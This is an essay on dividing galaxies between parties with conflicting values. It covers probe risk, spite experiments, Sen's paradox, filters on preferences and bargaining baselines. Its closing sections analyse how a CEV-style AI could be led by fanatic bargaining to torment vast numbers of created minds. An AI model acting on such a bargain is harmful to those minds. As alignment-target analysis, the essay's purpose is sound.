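Even if party A cares only about its own share, it can still have good reason to worry about party B's if something B makes could spread into A's. On a farm, this might be a weed or a disease. Between stars, the main candidate is a self-replicating probe, a machine that lands somewhere, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on.

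Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that the part of such a machine that does the copying might weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. For comparison, an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns. The probe would also need a rocket to slow down at its destination, so a fusion-powered version travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light would weigh 15 tonnes at launch. On arrival it would settle on an asteroid or planet, gather energy from the star, build more probes and launch them at the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to take nearly every star.

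Launching these probes would take little energy for a civilisation that can collect most of its star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output would launch a pair at each of 762 million galaxies. A less advanced replicator weighing 500 tons would raise this to 11,400 years of output, still a short time on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg were asking why no aliens have arrived, so they assumed the target galaxies were empty. Their calculation shows that B's machines could reach A's share, but not whether the machines could take it from someone already living there.

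Distance alone gives little protection here, because a probe doesn't need much more energy to reach a remote galaxy than a near one. It just coasts for longer. But the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies away too fast for anything to catch. A division could make use of that limit if it gave A and B opposite edges of the reachable region, but not if it mixed their stars within a single galaxy.

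B need not intend any of this. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a badly programmed probe whose copies mutate until they strip inhabited systems for material. The essay also covers deliberate malice, and either could start with a single group.

### How much danger a split can bear

Leave aside A's objection of 0.8 for the moment and suppose A cares only about its own share. If B's half destroys A's half with probability q, an equal split is worth (1 − q) × 0.707 to A. The even lottery is still worth 0.5, because if A wins there is no B to attack it, and if A loses it has nothing left to destroy. A prefers the split when

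(1 − q) × 0.707 > 0.5

which means that q must be below 0.293. A party with own-share preferences can therefore tolerate more than a one-in-four chance of losing everything to its neighbour. That is a generous margin, and it comes entirely from the square root. If A's utility is linear, any danger at all makes A prefer the lottery.

If A's share equals its odds p, the limit on q is 1 − √p. A party with a one-in-ten chance of winning can accept a 68 percent risk of destruction, while a party with a nine-in-ten chance can accept only 5 percent.

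More neighbours mean more sources of danger. Suppose n parties have equal odds and equal shares, and each of A's neighbours independently has a probability r of destroying A's share. Dividing then requires r to be below 12 percent with ten parties, 2.3 percent with a hundred, and about 0.0007 percent with a million. Each party therefore has to be much safer when there are many parties than when there are two.

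The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to JordanStone, made a similar point about disasters that spread everywhere. In his model, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Unless every planet fails in the same century, the survivors resettle the rest. The first few extra planets make humanity safer because they serve as backups. The risk is lowest at about six planets, then climbs to about 63 percent per century with a million. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the tradeoff they illustrate is real. A split protects the parties against each other's local accidents but creates more places where a shared catastrophe can begin.

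### Whether defence is easier than attack

The value of q depends on whether A could hold off what B sends. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations limited to known physics, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away.

Lasers would arrive without warning and could destroy a planet almost at once. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that had moved unpredictably would be safe. Fast projectiles can steer, so they could hit moving targets. But at nine tenths of the speed of light, they might give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning. The defender would only have to blind them or push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion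 ships have to brake, which would point their exhaust straight at the defenders and could reveal the attack.

The attacker would use replicators late in this war, once bombardment had opened gaps in the defender's sensor coverage, so that a few could hide, multiply and start fighting from inside. A defender that tracked every sizeable object entering its galaxy could destroy them before they multiplied. Millidge concludes that a prepared civilisation is very hard to dislodge and that an attacker would usually lose more than it gained by conquest.

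To be this safe, A would have to spread its people and industry among mobile habitats instead of building around stars, and would lose some energy and computing speed. The test can include these losses. If A uses a fraction c of its share on a perfect defence, the split is worth √(0.5 × (1 − c)), which is more than 0.5 as long as c is below one half. If A uses a fifth of its share and the defence is imperfect, it can accept a remaining risk of about 21 percent.

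JordanStone expects attack to beat defence, but admits that most people who have discussed the question disagree. The essay's analogy is nuclear weapons, which could destroy any country within an hour even though countries took centuries to build. A replicator could also study A's defences and redesign itself until it got through. Some dangers may have no defence, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. JordanStone estimates a 75 percent chance that replicators could end a galactic civilisation once somebody releases them.

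Lukas Finnveden answered that an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy the replicators' weapons before they became too dangerous. In the scenario quoted in the essay, probes kill civilisations that are still primitive, which is much easier. He put the chance that attack has the advantage at less than half. He was still worried about vacuum decay, though he noted that physicists think it more likely that vacuum decay is possible in principle than that anyone could trigger it. JordanStone agreed with most of this.

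The case for defence is the stronger of the two because it analyses particular weapons using known physics, while the nuclear analogy comes from Earth, where missiles arrive in half an hour. But the case for defence assumes a mature, watchful defender and very large distances between the parties. Within a single galaxy, Millidge expects defence to have only a small advantage, because targeting information is years or centuries old rather than millions of years old. The essay also sets aside espionage and persuasion, which might let B take A's share without firing a weapon. So q could reasonably be set well below 0.293 if each party gets whole galaxies and time to prepare, but not if the parties are dividing one newly settled galaxy.

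Aviel Parrack pointed out in another reply to JordanStone that if defence is easy, a civilisation that practises eternal torture is safe too, and those who launch ships to stop it will fail. A party that objects to B's possible mind crimes would then have to deal with the objection before B takes control of its share, because intervening later would fail.

### Wanting others to do badly

So far A has objected to what B does. A might instead dislike B, and mind B's success whatever B does with it. Suppose A's utility is √s − k√t, where √t is how well off B is and k is the strength of A's ill will. An equal split is worth 0.707 × (1 − k) to A, and an even lottery is worth 0.5 × (1 − k). A prefers the split when k is below 1. When k is above 1, A cares more about B's failure than about its own success, so it prefers the lottery, which gives an even chance that B gets nothing.

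An envious party may sound much the same in conversation, but it minds only that B has more than it does. An equal split would not harm it and losing the lottery would harm it badly, so envy is a reason to divide equally. One can tell envy from the other objection by asking A whether it would still want B's share to shrink if A's were already larger.

A third possibility is that A wants to punish B and can do so only by winning. If being able to punish B adds m to the value of winning, the lottery is worth 0.5 × (1 + m) to A, and A prefers the split only if m is below 0.414. B has an extra reason to want the split, because if it lost, it would be punished as well as left poor.

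Laboratory experiments show that mild ill will is common. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put people in groups of four, gave some of them an unearned advantage, and let everyone gamble for money. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' winnings anonymously, at a price of 2 to 25 cents per dollar destroyed. Nearly two thirds of players did, destroying about half of all the money. Richer players lost more, so envy or a sense of unfairness probably explains part of the destruction.

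In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) gave two players equal endowments and let each destroy some of the other's money, with nothing to gain from it. Players did this in less than 10 percent of decisions when the victim could tell who was responsible, but in almost 40 percent when random losses also occurred and the victim could not be sure whom to blame. This is a concern for dividing a galaxy, where a party might easily disguise an attack as an accident.

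People also pay to punish strangers. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), a bystander watched one player decide how many points, each worth money, to share with another. The bystander could then spend points to punish the first player, who lost three for each one spent. When the first player had given away less than half, around 60 percent of bystanders paid to punish, although the unfair split had cost them nothing.

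These results are better evidence of how common ill will is than of how strong it is. If two people are about equally rich, the most that one would pay to destroy a dollar of the other's money roughly measures k. Zizzo and Oswald's experiment could show at most that a player's k was 0.25 or higher, because the highest price was 25 cents per dollar destroyed. The punishing bystanders showed a k of at least a third. The split fails only when k is above 1, which would mean being willing to pay more than a dollar to destroy a dollar. None of the three experiments offered that option, so they don't show how many people would take it.

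Laboratory experiments probably overestimate ordinary spite. The sums are small, and a player may press a button for burning money mostly because the experiment offers it. Losing a few dollars is also far less serious than being tortured. But students in a laboratory have no history with each other, while parties to a real division may have fought for generations. It seems reasonable to assume that most parties have a k well below 1 and to look hard for exceptions, especially where there has been a war.

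Dividing resources doesn't always protect a party's enemies from it. A party with the technology to simulate people could punish an enemy by tormenting copies of that enemy in its own share. The enemy would then object to suffering in a share it doesn't control, so whoever draws up the division would need to repeat the test from the enemy's side.

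## Deciding which objections count

So far the test has counted every objection in full. If A says that B's use of its share does 0.8 of harm, the calculation includes 0.8, whether A objects to minds being tortured or to a neighbour singing hymns. Whoever draws up the division could decide instead that some objections don't count. In the running example, ignoring A's objection raises the value of the equal split to A from −0.093 to 0.707, and the value of the lottery from 0.1 to 0.5. The split now passes the test because A values it more than the lottery, although the shares are the same as before.

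Counting every objection means nobody has to judge anybody else's values, but it gives the most influence to whoever minds most about other people's business. With enough parties, it also becomes unworkable if each has a veto. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg points out that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for somebody, and so would doing nothing. A rule that allowed only actions that harmed nobody would therefore allow no action. Comparing a split with a lottery is less strict, because the lottery is bad for most people too, but one party with a strong enough objection can still make any split fail.

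### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) identifies a deeper problem with counting every preference. Most people would let individuals make some choices for themselves, such as whether to paint their own walls pink or sleep on their backs, even if a majority would prefer otherwise. Sen shows that even a very weak guarantee of this freedom can conflict with following a preference that everyone shares.

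His example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was once banned as obscene, and two men usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like to see Prude made to read it, and would rather read it himself than have it go to waste. The economics website Econlib sets out the rankings like this:

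| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Prude decides between reading the book and nobody reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd decides between reading it and nobody reading it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and the Pareto principle requires society to follow a unanimous preference, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

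Together, these rankings make it better that nobody reads the book than that Prude does, better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does, and better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does. The ranking goes in a circle, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. Sen proved more generally that no method of ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous ones, give at least two people the final say over at least one choice each, and avoid such circles.

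A split gives each party this kind of final say over its own share. Suppose the vegetarian, A, wants no slaughterhouse on either half of the farm, but if there has to be one, would rather run it and make it as painless as possible than let B run it. B, who is tired of A's lectures, most wants A to run a slaughterhouse and, failing that, wants to run one. These are the same two rankings as before. If each sibling controls half the land, A builds nothing and B builds a slaughterhouse. Both might prefer this split to a lottery, but both would rather A ran the slaughterhouse.

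The circle disappears if both siblings have own-share preferences. A then cares only about not running a slaughterhouse, and B cares only about running one, so both are happiest with the split, under which B runs it.

### Giving up a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered Sen in 1974 by letting people waive their rights. Under his rule, a person waives a right if using it would lead, through a chain of other people's choices, to an outcome they like less than giving way. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it rather than leave it unread, which is Prude's worst outcome. Prude therefore waives his right not to read. The two remaining rankings put Prude reading above Lewd reading, and Lewd reading above nobody reading, so they no longer form a circle. Prude reads the book, and by the same reasoning A ends up running the slaughterhouse.

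Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of liberty as consistent with the other conditions that Sen had combined, but it achieves this by weakening rights. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* calls Gibbard's proposal not completely satisfactory and suggests another way of weakening rights. It notes that this alternative has faults too, so readers have to decide which faults they find most acceptable.

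Sen later gave a more practical reply, doubting that anyone could enforce such a contract without destroying the liberty it was supposed to respect. Once Prude has agreed to read the book, he has an incentive to turn the pages without reading them, and Lewd has an incentive to get a copy in secret. Somebody would have to watch them both at home. The siblings could check on each other by looking over the fence, but a party that controls a distant galaxy would have to admit inspectors, and it may have wanted its own share precisely to avoid that. Contracts that pay a party for restraint are hard to enforce for the same reason.

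In the 1970 paper, Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on any rule for making choices than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. That would solve the problem, but a planner can't wait for it to happen. Several philosophers and economists have instead proposed leaving some preferences about other people's personal choices out of the calculation.

### Three ways to leave preferences out

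Ronald Dworkin's proposal, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), excludes the most. He divides preferences into *personal* ones, about what goods and liberties you get, and *external* ones, about what other people get. He thinks a government that treats its citizens as equals should add up only the personal ones. In his example, some people want a pool to swim in, and some of their neighbours, who don't swim, want them to have it. Dworkin calls including the neighbours' support a form of double counting, because it gives the swimmers' wishes more weight than other people's.

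A preference can mention other people and still be personal. If a white applicant wants a law school to exclude black applicants only to improve his own chances, Dworkin calls that preference personal, however ugly it is. If he wants white classmates because he despises black people, the preference depends on an external one and doesn't count. By the same reasoning, A's fear that B's self-replicating probes will invade A's share is personal. Dworkin's filter removes the rest of the harm function d(t), so apart from such dangers, A again has own-share preferences.

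The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Harsanyi was a utilitarian who measured the good of society by how far people get what they want. He replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and then excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our duties to other people come from goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Someone who feels malice still belongs to the moral community, and only the malicious part of his personality is excluded.

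This would affect the earlier case of parties who prefer the lottery out of ill will. Harsanyi would set k, the strength of their ill will, to zero, and an equal split would then pass. He would still give full weight to an objection to cruelty.

Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) distinguishes *input filters*, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from *output filters*, which allow every preference in but forbid certain results. Rights usually work as output filters. Goodin argues that a state disrespects the target of a degrading wish by weighing that wish at all, even if a right then prevents the state from acting on it. He therefore favours input filters, perhaps with output filters as a backup.

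Goodin also tries to avoid imposing outside standards, by using a person's other preferences to justify ignoring one of them. Sometimes a choice was badly informed and doesn't reflect what the person wants. Sometimes people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a man wishes he were less jealous. And sometimes everyone would do better if each person agreed to stop meddling provided the others did too.

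That last reason, which Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance, suits a division well when the parties mind each other's customs about equally. It fits the running example less well, because B has no objection to anything A does and so has nothing to give up in return. A could still agree to a general rule of tolerance because of disputes with other parties, but the planner would have to show that such disputes exist.

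### Hart's objection to Dworkin

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised Dworkin's argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Carlos Nino's *Rights*, 1992). Hart saw no double counting in the swimming pool example, since the swimmer and the neighbour each have one preference and each preference counts once. If anything, ignoring the neighbour's would be undercounting. He adds that when England legalised homosexual relationships in 1967, the support of heterosexuals with nothing to gain may well have made the difference. Dworkin's filter would exclude that support as well as the hostility of those who opposed the change.

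Hart thinks Dworkin has to change his argument when preferences are hostile. Nobody's vote counts twice when a majority bans something that a minority wants. If the ban is unjust, that is because of its content and its effect on people's lives, not because the majority's preferences are about other people. Losing a vote may mean only that you and your supporters are too few, and it need not mean that the majority holds you in contempt.

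Hart also notices that Dworkin's argument oddly gives people fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant, because it grants a right to a liberty only when prejudice would probably defeat that liberty in a vote. Yet people may still need the right, because personal preferences can threaten a liberty too. For example, people might suppress free speech to protect their own prosperity, and excluding external preferences would not stop them. Hart concludes that some liberties need protection because they matter so much to a human life, regardless of who wants to restrict them or why.

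These criticisms seem right, and they matter more for a planner than for Dworkin. He was writing about citizens, most of whom can vote and complain for themselves. The beings in B's share may be unable to do either. In that case the only preferences on their side are other people's, and a filter that removes every external preference would leave none.

### When a filter leaves everyone worse off

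Economists who judge policies only by people's welfare, known as *welfarists*, have a more general objection. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that anyone who gives fairness weight apart from its effect on welfare must, to be consistent, sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. Filtering preferences can have the same effect, as a small change to the running example shows.

Suppose B also objects to something A does, with the same threshold harm of 0.8. The parties are now in identical positions:

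| | Equal split | Even lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each party, counting objections | −0.093 | 0.1 |
| Each party, ignoring objections | 0.707 | 0.5 |

A planner who ignores the objections will recommend the split, even though both A and B would rather have the lottery. This leaves both worse off by their own standards, and no one else benefits.

Defenders of filters can reply that this depends on what the objections are. If A and B are enemies who would each rather gamble on ruining the other than live side by side, Harsanyi would say that ruining people does not contribute to their good, and that the split is better for them even if they disagree. That is a reasonable moral position, but the planner would still need both of them to agree to the split, and they would refuse.

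Whether the parties will accept a division is therefore a separate question from whether a party's refusal gives it a fair claim to better terms. Every preference matters to the first question, including malicious ones, because people act on preferences that a philosopher has ruled out. Such preferences should be excluded only when answering the second. If A refuses because of B's hymns, the planner might count the objection when predicting that A will refuse, but not ask B to accept worse terms because of it.

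Dropping the filter would also be sensible when all the parties want the same thing and nobody else is affected. Filters are meant to protect people from each other's preferences, and in the example above there is nobody to protect. This exception wouldn't cover two parties who both wanted to torment a third being that had no say in the division.

### Preferences about Steve

Cederborg first proposed his own filter in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In the version Cederborg criticises, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates negotiate as if a random draw among their votes would decide the outcome. He argues that this gives extra bargaining power to anyone who wants to hurt others,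 such as a few fanatics who want heretics punished.

He blames the fact that nobody in a population of billions has any real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. His remedy, stated for an ordinary person called Steve, is that a preference about Steve counts only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The preference is a form of concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

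The same rule applies to everyone whose wishes the AI follows, so Steve gets no special treatment. It excludes fewer preferences than Dworkin's filter, because it allows a neighbour's wish for Steve to have a swimming pool. Unlike Harsanyi's filter, it doesn't require anybody to decide whether a preference is malicious. It excludes a wish to change Steve for the sake of tidiness, just as it excludes a wish to hurt him, unless he agrees.

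Cederborg's 2025 essay gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Billions of other people would prefer him not to like it. They agree about everything else, everyone feels equally strongly, nobody cares about autonomy as such, and the AI could change Dave without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will change him, while one that gives people influence over preferences about themselves will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both in every case, and that this influence is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe for individuals.

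The example is well chosen because the harm to Dave is so small. Most people would probably still side with him, which suggests that we object to more than cruelty when others want to remake somebody. A strict welfarist will answer that billions of small satisfactions outweigh one man's wish to keep a habit. The example doesn't refute this answer, but it shows that a welfarist has to accept a conclusion most people would probably reject.

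The first condition leaves a large gap. Suppose the billions sincerely believe that knuckle-cracking will ruin Dave's hands. Their preference then comes from concern for his well-being, so under the 2023 rule it counts without his approval. Many persecutors have believed that they were saving their victims' souls. Hart similarly says that majorities who suppress what they think sinful may act out of concern for the sinner. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of "well-being" to exclude the worst cases. Such a reading would probably exclude torture, but whether it would exclude compulsory religious education is less clear.

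A planner could narrow the gap by requiring that Steve would recognise the concern as one about his own good. This would bring the first condition close to the second, and would sometimes prevent others from helping a person who is confused or misinformed about what is good for them. That drawback seems acceptable when the parties are capable of negotiating a division.

### Comparing the filters on three objections

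Three preferences show where the filters differ: A objects to B tormenting minds that B has created, A objects to B's religion, and B wants A punished. Dworkin, Harsanyi and Goodin were writing about societies under one government, and Cederborg about a single AI, so the table applies their principles to a case they didn't consider.

| Filter | A minds the torment of created minds | A minds B's religion | B wants A punished |
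|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Dworkin | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Harsanyi | Counts | Counts, unless it comes from ill will or a mistake | Excluded if it is malice or resentment |
| Goodin | Probably counts | Excluded if each side would give up minding the other's religion | Probably excluded |
| Cederborg | Depends on whether the rule covers created minds | Excluded, unless A is concerned for B or B approves | Excluded, unless it is for A's good or A approves |

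The filters give the most similar results for preferences about punishment, with the main exceptions being punishments that have some further purpose. If B wants A punished to deter future attacks on B's share, Dworkin would call the preference personal and count it. If B thinks that A simply deserves to suffer, Harsanyi might not exclude the preference, because a believer in retribution will say that the motive is justice, not resentment.

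Excluding the wish to punish can also change the result of the test. If B prefers the lottery only because winning would let it punish A, excluding that wish leaves B with no claim to compensation for accepting the split, though B may still reject it.

The filters differ more on religion. Harsanyi's excludes hostile motives, but someone can be distressed by a neighbour's religion without wishing the neighbour harm. Harsanyi's filter still counts that distress if careful thought and better information wouldn't remove it. Cederborg's excludes it unless the objector is worried about the neighbour's soul, so it gives a missionary's objection more weight than that of someone who merely finds the ritual ugly. Under Goodin's, the result depends on whether the neighbour has a similar objection to offer in exchange.

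The choice of filter can decide whether a split passes. Suppose A's 0.8 consists of 0.3 for the torment and 0.5 for the religion, both as threshold harms. With everything counted, A prefers the lottery. With only the torment counted, the split is worth 0.407 and the lottery 0.35, so the split passes. If the two figures were swapped, ignoring the religion would leave 0.5 of harm, above the limit of 0.414, and the split would fail. A planner therefore needs a separate figure for each thing A minds, because the total alone isn't enough to work out what a filter would remove.

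The torment of created minds is the most serious of the three cases, and the one where the filters' results differ most. Dworkin's filter excludes A's objection because A wants nothing for itself. This is hard to accept, and would be a good reason to reject his filter for this purpose even without Hart's criticism. Dworkin could reply that if the minds are people, their own wish not to suffer is personal and counts in full, but that is true only if somebody has already decided to count them.

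### Whether created minds are covered

Cederborg's rule has the same gap. As he states it, the rule applies to each individual in the group whose wishes the AI follows. Created minds do appear in his 2023 thought experiment, but as victims that an AI makes in order to hurt someone who cares about them. He doesn't say whether anyone needs their approval to count a preference about them. There are at least three ways to read the rule:

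- If created minds are outside the group, the rule doesn't restrict preferences about them. A's concern for them and B's wish to torment them both count, and the stronger one wins.
- If A's objection is really about B, because A wants to change what B does, it counts only if it is concern for B or B approves. It will usually be excluded.
- If created minds are inside the group, A's objection counts as concern for their well-being, and B's wish is excluded unless they would approve of it.

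The second reading can't be right in general, because it would exclude even A's wish not to be hit by B if B didn't approve. Almost any complaint about someone's behaviour is partly about that person. A better rule would classify a preference by whose life or body it mainly concerns. A's wish not to be hit mainly concerns A, just as a preference about whether a mind is tormented mainly concerns that mind.

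The third reading fits Cederborg's reasoning best. He wants to protect individuals from a far more powerful agent, and hardly anyone is more exposed to such an agent than a mind running on its computers. But the approval condition becomes dangerous when a party can design the beings whose approval that party needs. As Forethought's point about willing servitude suggests, B could build minds that approve of whatever B does to them. B could also create billions of minds that share its views and claim a vote for each. A planner who extends the rule to created minds should therefore ignore any approval that a party has designed into them, and should settle the parties' shares before any party can create more voters for its side.

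Even then, a filter on preferences would not protect these minds in a split. If one AI ran everything, it could exclude B's wish to torment them by giving that wish no weight. In a split, B runs its own share and can act on the wish whether or not anyone else counts it. Protecting these minds therefore requires Goodin's second line of defence, a filter on outcomes, which here would limit what B may do with its share.

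## Choosing the baseline and keeping threats from paying

Whether B gains or loses by accepting a limit on how it uses its share depends on the baseline, which is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. Suppose a deal gives B half the resources but forbids one use of them. B gains if it would otherwise have lost everything. But if B already held that half and could use it freely, the deal is a loss, and B can reasonably ask for compensation.

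The lottery has been the baseline so far, but the parties might instead fall back on an unrestricted split, on majority rule, or on leaving the resources unused. Suppose the two parties in the running example consider an equal split in which B gives up the use that A objects to. A's half is worth 0.707 to A, and B's half is worth 0.707 minus the value B placed on that use. The last column of the table shows how large that loss can be before B would do better without a deal.

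| If there is no agreement | A's utility | B's utility | Largest loss B would accept unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.207 |
| Unrestricted equal split | −0.093 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Majority rule, A's side larger | 1 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Majority rule, B's side larger | −0.8 | 1 | B refuses half the resources even with no limit |
| Nobody uses the resources | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |

The deal is the same in every row. If the baseline is the lottery, B gives up a use worth as much as 0.207 and A owes B nothing. If the baseline is the unrestricted split, A has to compensate B for the whole loss. If the baseline is majority rule, the larger side has no reason to negotiate, because it can take everything.

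The baseline also affects whether a plain split is acceptable. If A gets 70 percent and B gets 30 percent with no limits, A's utility is 0.037 and B's is 0.548. Both prefer this split to leaving the resources unused, but A prefers the lottery to the split.

There is no agreed way to choose the baseline. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like an unrestricted split, in which they give to the charities that different moral theories recommend in proportion to their confidence in each theory. A reader commenting on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, imagined becoming dictator of the world and wanting to behave decently. The reader considered dividing everything equally among living people or leaving everything as it was, and thought people would justifiably object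 to either.

In a real negotiation, the drafter can't choose the baseline, because each party compares an offer with what it expects to happen if it walks out. Forethought notes that this expectation can change over time, as can the parties' power. Only someone with the authority to impose a result can set a baseline. A court has that authority, and the designers of an AI that acts for everyone would have it. The best-known attempt to set a baseline concerns an AI of that kind.

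### A parliament that bargains as if by lottery

Cederborg criticises the proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In the current version, on Arbital, the AI acts only where most people would agree under those conditions. If they would all want to avoid extinction but would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents extinction and does nothing about toppings.

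For disagreements that matter more than toppings, Yudkowsky borrowed a method that philosophers had designed for a single undecided person. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine that each moral theory someone finds plausible sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to that person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, and the delegates can be deceived about this because they are imaginary.

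The pretence protects minorities. Without it, a bloc with 51 percent of the votes could ignore everyone else, but a bloc that believes any vote might decide the outcome has a reason to make concessions even to a small group. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates count only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count vertebrates and favour the clams. Ten count all animals, and twenty follow a rule against pork. Few delegates rank the curry first, but the ten who care about clams bargain hard against the linguine, and the sixty who oppose pork do the same against the pie. Kira probably has the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it.

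Newberry and Ord distinguish this from random dictatorship because the delegates bargain first, with the lottery only as the baseline, and may all end up voting for a compromise.

For coherent extrapolated volition, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Arbital gives the hopeful example of vegans, who would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, since hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals once technology had made it unnecessary. A small group that cared strongly could therefore get animals protected. This works because the strong preference is against doing harm.

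### The fanatics and the heretics

Cederborg asks what happens when the strong preference is for doing harm. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for maximum punishment, and every other delegate believes those votes have some chance of winning. The fanatics offer to vote for a lesser punishment if most of the heretics' delegates do the same. Each heretic's delegate prefers a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, and accepts. The lesser punishment then has the most votes, so the AI carries it out.

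The lesser punishment can still be appalling, because the deal requires only that the AI could think of something far worse. Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tormenting those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

No delegate makes a mistake in this story. The deal Pareto-dominates the lottery the delegates expect, since each side prefers it by its own standards. It is still horrifying, and it dominates only because that lottery is even worse. A real draw would have been much better for the heretics. If one person in a million is a fanatic, it would spare them 999,999 times in a million, while the deal makes their punishment certain.

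Newberry and Ord argue that a moral theory can't gain influence in the parliament by treating more decisions as very important, because its number of delegates is fixed. That is true of the stakes for the theory itself, but the fanatics get their influence from how much is at stake for everybody else. As Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, the worse the harm someone wants to inflict, the more they can ask for in return for not inflicting it.

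### How small a hostile minority can be

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry agreeing with Cederborg and giving some numbers. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth this to the other 99 percent:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

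The others would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 percent can demand that all the resources be used their way in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a baseline.

The general condition follows in one step. If f is the fraction of people who want hell for the others and hell is H times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − f) − f·H to the rest. This is zero or less when

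f ≥ 1/(1 + H)

| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Fraction of people who can demand everything |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 9.1 percent |
| 100 times | 0.99 percent |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 percent |
| 1 million times | about one in a million |

In the running example H is 0.8, so B would need a 56 percent chance of winning, and it has only 50 percent.

Yudkowsky's numbers assume that the 99 percent all want the same heaven. If they disagree, they are far weaker. Suppose n parties have equal chances of winning, and one of them wants hell for everyone else. Each ordinary party gets 1 if it wins, gets nothing if another ordinary party wins, and loses H if the hostile party wins. It then has a 1/n chance of gaining 1 and the same chance of losing H. If H is more than 1, it would rather give up everything than take that gamble, even if only one party among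 billions is hostile.

These conditions show the most that the others would concede, but they may concede less. One standard prediction, Nash bargaining, is that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the baseline. Suppose utility is linear in resources, and the fanatics would value all the resources for harmless purposes as highly as creating hell. If the 99 percent and the 1 percent bargain as two equal parties, the fanatics get 51 percent of the resources. If the product includes every person's gain separately, they get 2 percent. If they had no wish to hurt anyone, they would get 1 percent under either rule.

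Counting people individually greatly weakens the fanatics but doesn't remove their advantage. Under that rule their share is f + f²H, which reaches 100 percent when hell is 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg's story sets no limit on how bad a hell a powerful AI could devise.

An unrestricted split is a better baseline than the lottery if the fanatics have to control the heretics to hurt them. The heretics then keep 99 percent of the resources and stay out of reach, so the outcome without an agreement is worth 0.99 to them. But Yudkowsky's note describes an opponent who does 100 units of harm with resources that would do at most 1 unit of good in friendly hands. If the fanatics can do that much harm within their own share, by creating victims the heretics care about, the split is worth 0.99 − 1.00, the same as the lottery. As shown earlier, harm proportional to a party's share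 lowers the value of the split and the lottery equally.

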